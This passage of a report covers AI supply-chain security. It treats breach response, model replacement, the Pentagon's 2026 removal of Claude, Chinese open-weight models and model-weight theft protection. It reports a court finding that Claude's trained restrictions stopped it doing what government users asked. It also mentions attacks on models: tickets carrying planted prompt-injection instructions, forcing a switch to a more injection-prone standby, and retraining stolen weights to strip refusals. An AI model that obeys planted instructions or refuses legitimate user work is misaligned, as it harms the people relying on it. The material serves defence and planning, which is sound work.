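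4. **Preserve evidence.** Someone downloads the tickets, the administrator log and the list of users, and copies the order system's own log before its normal deletion date. The shop keeps the account open for now, since closing it may erase the supplier's records.
5. **Rotate the secrets the supplier held.** Engineers search the downloaded tickets for keys and passwords and replace each one at the service that issued it. Cursor's attacker found credentials that users had sent to its support team. The new secrets must not go into the help desk.

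While the help desk is cut off, staff answer customers from the mailbox, without ticket history. That is unpleasant but tolerable for a day, and the shop should be willing to cut the help desk off on suspicion alone, as Notion did when it left Fireworks after seeing only stolen test data. Somebody on duty needs permission to start the cut-off at night without a meeting. Switching the help desk off for an hour twice a year will show what else depends on it, such as refund approvals that staff give inside a ticket.

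### Planned replacement

If the shop decides to leave the model's maker because nobody will provide an audit report on its inference provider, six months is a reasonable timetable.

| Month | Work | Done when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a substitute | The new supplier has stated in writing who runs the model, where, and what they keep |
| 2 and 3 | Rebuild instructions, filters and tool formats | A test copy handles ordinary conversations |
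| 4 | Retest with fresh planted tickets | The success rate is no worse than the old model's |
| 5 | Move conversations across in stages | All traffic has run on the new model for two weeks |
| 6 | Close the old account | The old key fails, and the supplier has confirmed deletion |

The first month is also the shop's best chance to negotiate contract terms, because it hasn't signed yet.

Rebuilding takes longest because so much of the application was built around the old model. The new model may write a refund as "100.00 USD" where the application expects a number, and the application should reject malformed output instead of guessing what it means. If the old model's maker screened hostile input before it reached the model, the shop has to add its own screening. If the shop also changes the model that turns each ticket into a list of numbers for the search index, it has to rebuild the index,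 because numbers from different models aren't comparable. All 300,000 tickets then go through the new model, which is a good time to mask the names in them.

The retest needs 590 planted tickets per version, the same as for any other change of model. After that, changing the name in the old maker's row of the responsibility table isn't enough, because the new supplier may leave screening to its customers, or run the model on its own machines where the old one used an inference provider.

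The new supplier belongs in the inventory from the day it receives its first real conversation. The audit scope has to cover both suppliers while they overlap, and the old one until it has deleted the shop's data. If the shop switches in July, its auditor will need evidence about both suppliers for that year. Finally, the shop has to remove the old supplier's access and its entry on the firewall's list, which several of Qubole's former customers never did.

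### When a standby model is safe to use

A standby model lets the assistant keep working after a cut-off, and many gateways can switch to one automatically when requests fail. But switching to an untested standby may remove controls. The application might misread the standby's tool requests, or the standby's supplier might store conversations that the shop's usual supplier deletes.

Attackers can also exploit automatic switching. A thief with the assistant's key can use up its daily spending cap and force a switch to the standby model, which may obey planted instructions more often. The standby therefore has to pass the planted-ticket tests with its own instructions and filters, and have its own key, cap and retention terms. Until it does, the order-status menu is a safer fallback.

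The standby also needs enough capacity. At five requests per conversation, the assistant makes 100,000 requests a day, or about 70 a minute on average and perhaps 200 at busy times. A new account limited to 50 a minute would fail almost at once. The shop can check all this by sending the standby 1% of its conversations, or 200 a day, although one more company would then read customers' messages.

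### Two suppliers in one cloud region

On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region took many unrelated services offline. AWS traced it to a conflict between two of the automated programs that maintain the network address of DynamoDB, a managed database. The conflict left the address record empty, so other programs couldn't find the database. AWS restored the record in about three hours, but services that depended on DynamoDB, including the one that starts rented machines, took most of the day to recover. Perplexity, an AI search company, also went down. Offering models from several makers didn't protect it, because its own service relied on AWS.

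Sharing a cloud region can greatly increase the time two model suppliers are down together. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, they will be down together for about 13 minutes a year, but if a fifth of each supplier's downtime comes from outages in a shared cloud region, that rises to almost nine hours.

The shop should ask each supplier which cloud company and region it uses, including for logins. It also has to check where its own assistant runs, because a standby model in another region is useless if the assistant is offline. Running a second copy of the assistant and its database elsewhere is expensive, so a small shop may do better with a plain web page, hosted by another company, that gives a phone number.

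### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Defense Department had to do both kinds of work in 2026, after it banned Anthropic's models. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025, and contractors had built Claude into their own products. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

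On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but the department later narrowed the ban to work on defense contracts.

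| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth allows six months for removal, until 27 August |
| Early March | The formal designation follows; a memo allows 180 days, until 2 September |
| 26 March | A California judge suspends the designation and the two orders |
| 2 April | A second memo restarts the 180 days, until 29 September |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to report all use by 1 August and remove it by 1 September |
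| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | A Washington appeals court upholds a parallel designation |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The March injunction didn't stop the removal, because it left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the April memo was almost identical to the March one but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

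Agencies where staff used Claude as a separate tool cut it off quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the first day, and Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. Finding out what relied on Claude took longer. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

### What contractors had to find

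The Air Force laboratory asked contractors to find every Anthropic product or service in their systems. As Breaking Defense points out, software companies buy from one another, so a user may not know that an application calls Claude. The AI feature in the shop's help desk would have been just as easy to miss.

Another difficulty was tracing code written by Anthropic or with Claude's help. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes a prediction of "a flurry of waiver requests", partly because contractors would struggle to rule out open-source code that Anthropic had written. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over products containing work done with Claude's help. A program that an engineer wrote with Claude looks like any other, and no bill of materials would list Claude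 as a component.

The March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work.

By 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses to analyse intelligence, had switched months earlier, he said. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC story carried by Prensa Libre, reported in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The removal had taken about seven months.

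Palantir's technology chief said replacing Claude had no operational impact, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Michael said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Both men had reason to present the switch as a success. Speed and user preference also don't show whether the controls built around Claude work with its replacements.

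### The arguments in court

The department argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Michael's memo described "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic answered that once a copy of Claude runs on the department's systems, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The department and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before using it.

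In California, the government backed away from its claim of remote access, and Judge Rita Lin accepted Anthropic's account. She ruled that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising them, and noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. She also confirmed that the department could choose any AI supplier.

The appeals court ruled the opposite way, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that it would work when needed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his view that the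 department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the model's design.

The court in California applied a law about sabotage by "an adversary", while the court in Washington applied one that covers manipulation by "any person", a term that fits an American company more easily.

Both sides have a point on the technical question. Anthropic can't change a copy that is already running, but any maker can train its next model differently, and tests may miss the difference. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models whose workings outsiders can't inspect, so the models that replaced it carry the same risk. Michael himself said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and using several protects against this risk better than banning one maker.

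The ban on defense work remains in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to take the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Contractors may still use Claude in other work, as MeriTalk reported in April, but a company that sells similar software to military and civilian customers would have to maintain two versions. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. If Anthropic wins, some contractors will have rebuilt their products unnecessarily.

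### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned that American companies were creating a similar problem with Chinese open-weight models. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the three used such models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

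The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying it after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to Smalley's summary, the chairmen warn that removing the models once they are established would take several years and billions of dollars.

The foreword's figures of years and billions refer to the earlier hardware, while it says replacing models adapted from Chinese ones "can take months of work". Months is plausible for one company that knows where its models are. The Pentagon needed seven months for a single supplier, even though it could give its contractors orders and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. Across a whole economy, removal could well take years, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another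 product. The chairmen recommend an AI bill of materials, which would help with removing models from any country. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because the model was good, fast and cheap. The chairmen largely accept that reasoning. They find that no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance customers want, and building one that does is among their main proposals.

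Companies can also answer part of the security objection by running these models on their own machines, because then no text has to go to China. This doesn't address the chairmen's concern that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

### What downloaded weights solve

| Event | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The maker closes the customer's account | The model stops | The model keeps running |
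| The maker changes or retires the model | The customer has to adapt | The customer keeps its copy |
| The maker tightens its licence | New terms may apply at renewal | Usually affects only later versions |
| Training has left a hidden weakness | Only the maker can retrain the model | The customer can retrain it, if it finds the weakness |
| A government bans the model | The customer must remove it | The customer must remove it |
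| The cloud region fails | The model stops if it runs there | The model stops if it runs there |

A downloaded copy of a model does not protect against a ban. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic couldn't switch off the copies on the department's systems, but the department still had to remove them.

Licences cause problems more slowly. The chairmen report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep its old copy, but that copy would fall behind newer models, and nobody else would be obliged to fix its weaknesses.

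For the shop, the main advantage of open weights is that several inference providers can run the same model. If one provider has a break-in, the shop can move to another in days and keep most of its instructions and filters. It still has to retest because, as Gao and colleagues found, providers' versions of the same model can differ. It also has to make sure the two providers don't rent their machines in the same region.

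## Protecting model weights on rented cloud machines

Companies that make AI models depend on suppliers too. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on machines that belong to Amazon, Google and other cloud companies, so it has to protect valuable model weights in buildings it doesn't own.

The most valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids these costs. To run the model, the thief needs only suitable machines and knowledge of its architecture, the way its parts fit together. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

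A company can't revoke stolen model weights the way it can cancel a stolen API key. The thief can share them, run the model without the maker's filters or monitoring, and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

Theft does the most damage while the stolen model is more capable than the models anyone can download. It could still harm customers later, because access to the weights makes it much easier to write planted instructions that work against assistants like the shop's.

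### Who can reach the weights

Encryption can't protect model weights while an ordinary chip is using them, and during that time people at several companies may be able to access the weights.

The developer's own staff need some access to the weights to do their work. Anthropic (2026) lists controls it planned in October 2024, under which employees would have to give a reason, get approval and use a hardware security key for temporary access. It also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders. A developer can do all this without the cloud provider's help. Keeping weights in a rented data centre may even be safer than keeping them on laptops, where researchers at AI companies sometimes still had them, according to a speaker in the 2025 talk *Security*.

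The cloud company's administrators control the software that the rented machines run on, and its technicians can open the racks. The company is usually also responsible for physical security, so the tenant doesn't choose the guards or watch the cameras.

The hardware maker writes the firmware, the software built into each chip. A mistake or hidden function in the firmware could undermine every security control that depends on it, and neither the developer nor the cloud company can easily find it.

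Other suppliers may have a less direct route to the weights, such as a software package on the machines that run the model. Reports in 2026 linked incidents at several AI developers to one testing supplier they shared. A developer should therefore give testers separate, temporary accounts and log what they do, as it would for its own staff.

Each extra data centre adds another copy of the weights and another group of technicians. The extra copies let customers switch to a second cloud when the first one fails. But RAND recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, so a developer has to weigh reliability against the risk of theft.

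### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the developer can do | Examples of what the cloud company or chipmaker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins, regular updates | Run an ordinary commercial data centre |
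| SL2 | Most professionals looking for easy targets | Keep weights on servers only, with the keys in a key management system | Guard the building and log visitors |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Give few people access, through software that makes copying hard | Search for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Four independent layers of security; occasional tests of employees' integrity | Build limits on outgoing data into the hardware |
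| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight independent layers of security | Isolate the network completely; prove mathematically that key hardware works as designed |

A cloud customer can reach RAND's first two security levels, SL1 and SL2, by choosing a reputable provider and handling its own share of the security well. At SL3, it starts to need the data centre operator's cooperation, since only the operator can search the building for hidden devices. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, which may mean changing how the data centre is set up.

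Limits on outgoing data are useful because weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the machines holding them send customers 2 megabytes of text a second. If a physical device caps outgoing data at that rate, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy the weights, and no customer would get an answer during that time. A thief who used only 1% of the capacity to avoid notice would need over three years. But RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought they would work with little inconvenience to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful.

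A cap does little to protect a developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some techniques in a brief conversation, or learn them from a glance at a screen.

Another SL4 measure is confidential computing, the technology behind attestation. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step in protecting weights, though RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. A tenant can use it only if the cloud company offers chips that support it. It is also weakest against the cloud company's technicians, whom a tenant has most reason to worry about, because they have the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail require.

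The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide rather than a complete standard, but they are still the best available way to compare what developers promise.

### Anthropic's security standard of 2025

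Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect in May 2025. Its ASL-3 safeguards are for models that could, for example, help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Under ASL-3, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

| Covered by the standard | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, hacktivists and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attacks |
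| State hackers who use broad, untargeted methods | State hackers who specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | None named |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

Until that month, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It justified the wider exclusion by arguing that relatively few employees could steal a model. It also thought weapons-makers were more likely to get help from a widely shared trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from stolen weights.

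Anthropic applied the same criteria to rented machines and had to document how its models would meet them "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". A developer can write such a document without being able to change the partner's building, so the clause could protect the weights only as far as Anthropic's agreements with its cloud companies allowed.

### The dispute over cloud insiders

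In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have one.
2. Claude is available in so many of these companies' regions that its weights must be in many ordinary data centres.
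3. With a senior executive's approval, a team at one of the companies could reach the machines and alter the access logs.
4. A skilled team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

For the fourth step, he cited a paper in which Anthropic described protections that he believed most data centres lacked. He objected mainly to the gap between Anthropic's promise and its practice, and didn't consider its choice especially reckless. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year.

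Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He wouldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the complaint.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, argued that the policy didn't cover the scenario. He read "insiders" as a term that can include people at partner companies with authorised access, citing a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft while AI was no more capable than it was then.

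Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought people outside Anthropic would be a minority of those covered, because few of them had authorised access to weights. But the footnote refers more broadly to access to the systems that process weights. He later wrote that he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way.

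The policy's text supports Habryka's reading of "insider". The footnote about insiders is attached to "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation of the exclusion refers only to employees. Karnofsky's reading would also, oddly, let Anthropic shrink the list of attackers it must defend against by giving more outsiders access.

But the text isn't enough to show that Anthropic broke its promise, because Habryka inferred how the machines were set up from public information and didn't know what Anthropic had arranged with its cloud companies. Clinton's assurance is equally hard for an outsider to check. An independent auditor with access to both companies' records could settle the question.

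A cloud technician who accepts a bribe could also steal the weights without an executive's approval, and RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery and extortion. A secret order from an executive is not the most likely way to lose the weights, so a developer should plan for dishonest cloud staff regardless of how its policy defines them.

### What developers promise now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), in force since 8 July, no longer contains the list of attackers, the definitions of insiders or the clause about outside environments. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to publish a report on its risks and security measures every three to six months. If Clinton's account is right, those protections still cover the machines Anthropic rents.

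Anthropic says that specific lists of controls proved too rigid. Flexibility helps when threats change quickly, but it makes a promise harder to check. Habryka could challenge Anthropic over the word "insiders" only because the old policy specified which attackers it covered.

In its new policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for some future models, including those that could fully automate AI research. It doesn't commit to following this recommendation alone, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It does promise ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers, and had started those projects by April 2026.

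Google is in a different position because it owns its data centres and designs many of its own AI chips. A technician who copied Gemini's weights there would be a Google insider, and Google can alter its buildings without another company's permission. Yet in 2025, according to Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't designed to stop organised criminals or insiders.

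Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study, also found no concrete security measures in OpenAI's commitments at that time, even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so it needs its cloud providers' help as much as Anthropic does. Without a public commitment, outsiders have nothing to hold a company to, though its security may still be good.

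### Designing for SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they concentrate on measures that they say developers cannot add at short notice.

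| Part | What the draft requires | Why work has to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Shielding against leaked radio signals, no wireless devices, interlocking doors at every entrance | Builders should include the shielding during construction |
| Chips | Memory that the chip itself can close to the computer around it; protection against tampering | Chipmakers need years to develop these features |
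| Network | No outside connections; a physical limit on data leaving the area that holds the weights | Developers may have to reorganise how they train models |
| Staff | Deep background checks, and two authorised people present at all times | Developers may need the government's help to vet people |

Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so the chips can't protect themselves if that processor fails to do so. Commercial chips' security designs also don't cover physical attacks. A developer can't add the missing circuits to a rented chip, so it has to ask for them while the chipmaker is still planning its next generation of chips.

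The network requirement could slow training. Each area that holds weights must be inside a single building, and staff must use encrypted disks to carry any transfer above the data limit. Developers that train one model across several sites currently exchange data continuously, but under the draft they might have to exchange it once a day by courier. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be impossible, and they ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be a safe enough alternative.

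A network with no outside connections also couldn't answer the shop's customers. The draft is mainly for developers that use their most capable models internally, to automate AI research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a different design for running finished models, with strict separation between parts of the system and links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND now believes such data centres "can be built today with proven technologies", a more optimistic view than it held in 2024. But their software is fixed and their connections are limited, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

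Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He gives no breakdown, and any large AI data centre is expensive, so the estimate doesn't show how much extra a developer would pay for SL5. He proposes that the US government own the facilities and start with small pilots that run models but don't train them. He also wants the government to study whether existing data centres could be converted, which matters most to companies that already rent them.

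The case for starting now is strongest for chips and buildings, because spending more later can't make up for lost years. The case for moving every model into such a facility is weaker, because the restrictions would slow ordinary work considerably and experts disagree widely about the benefits. A developer could keep ordinary models on rented clouds and reserve a specially built site for those that would be most dangerous if stolen. Nevo suggests using the pilots this way, as emergency shelters for models found after training to need more protection.

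Standards for less extreme levels are also being developed. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), looks for gaps in current practice and makes basic recommendations. NIST's July agenda for a workshop on the subject (2026) listed a talk on a RAND standard for SL3. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends starting with today's best practices and adding stricter levels in phases, so that companies can demonstrate their security to customers and insurers.

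With such a standard, a developer could write "SL3" into a lease and have an auditor check compliance. Until one exists, the developer has to negotiate the details before signing, including who may open the racks, who can read the access logs and how fast data may leave the machines.
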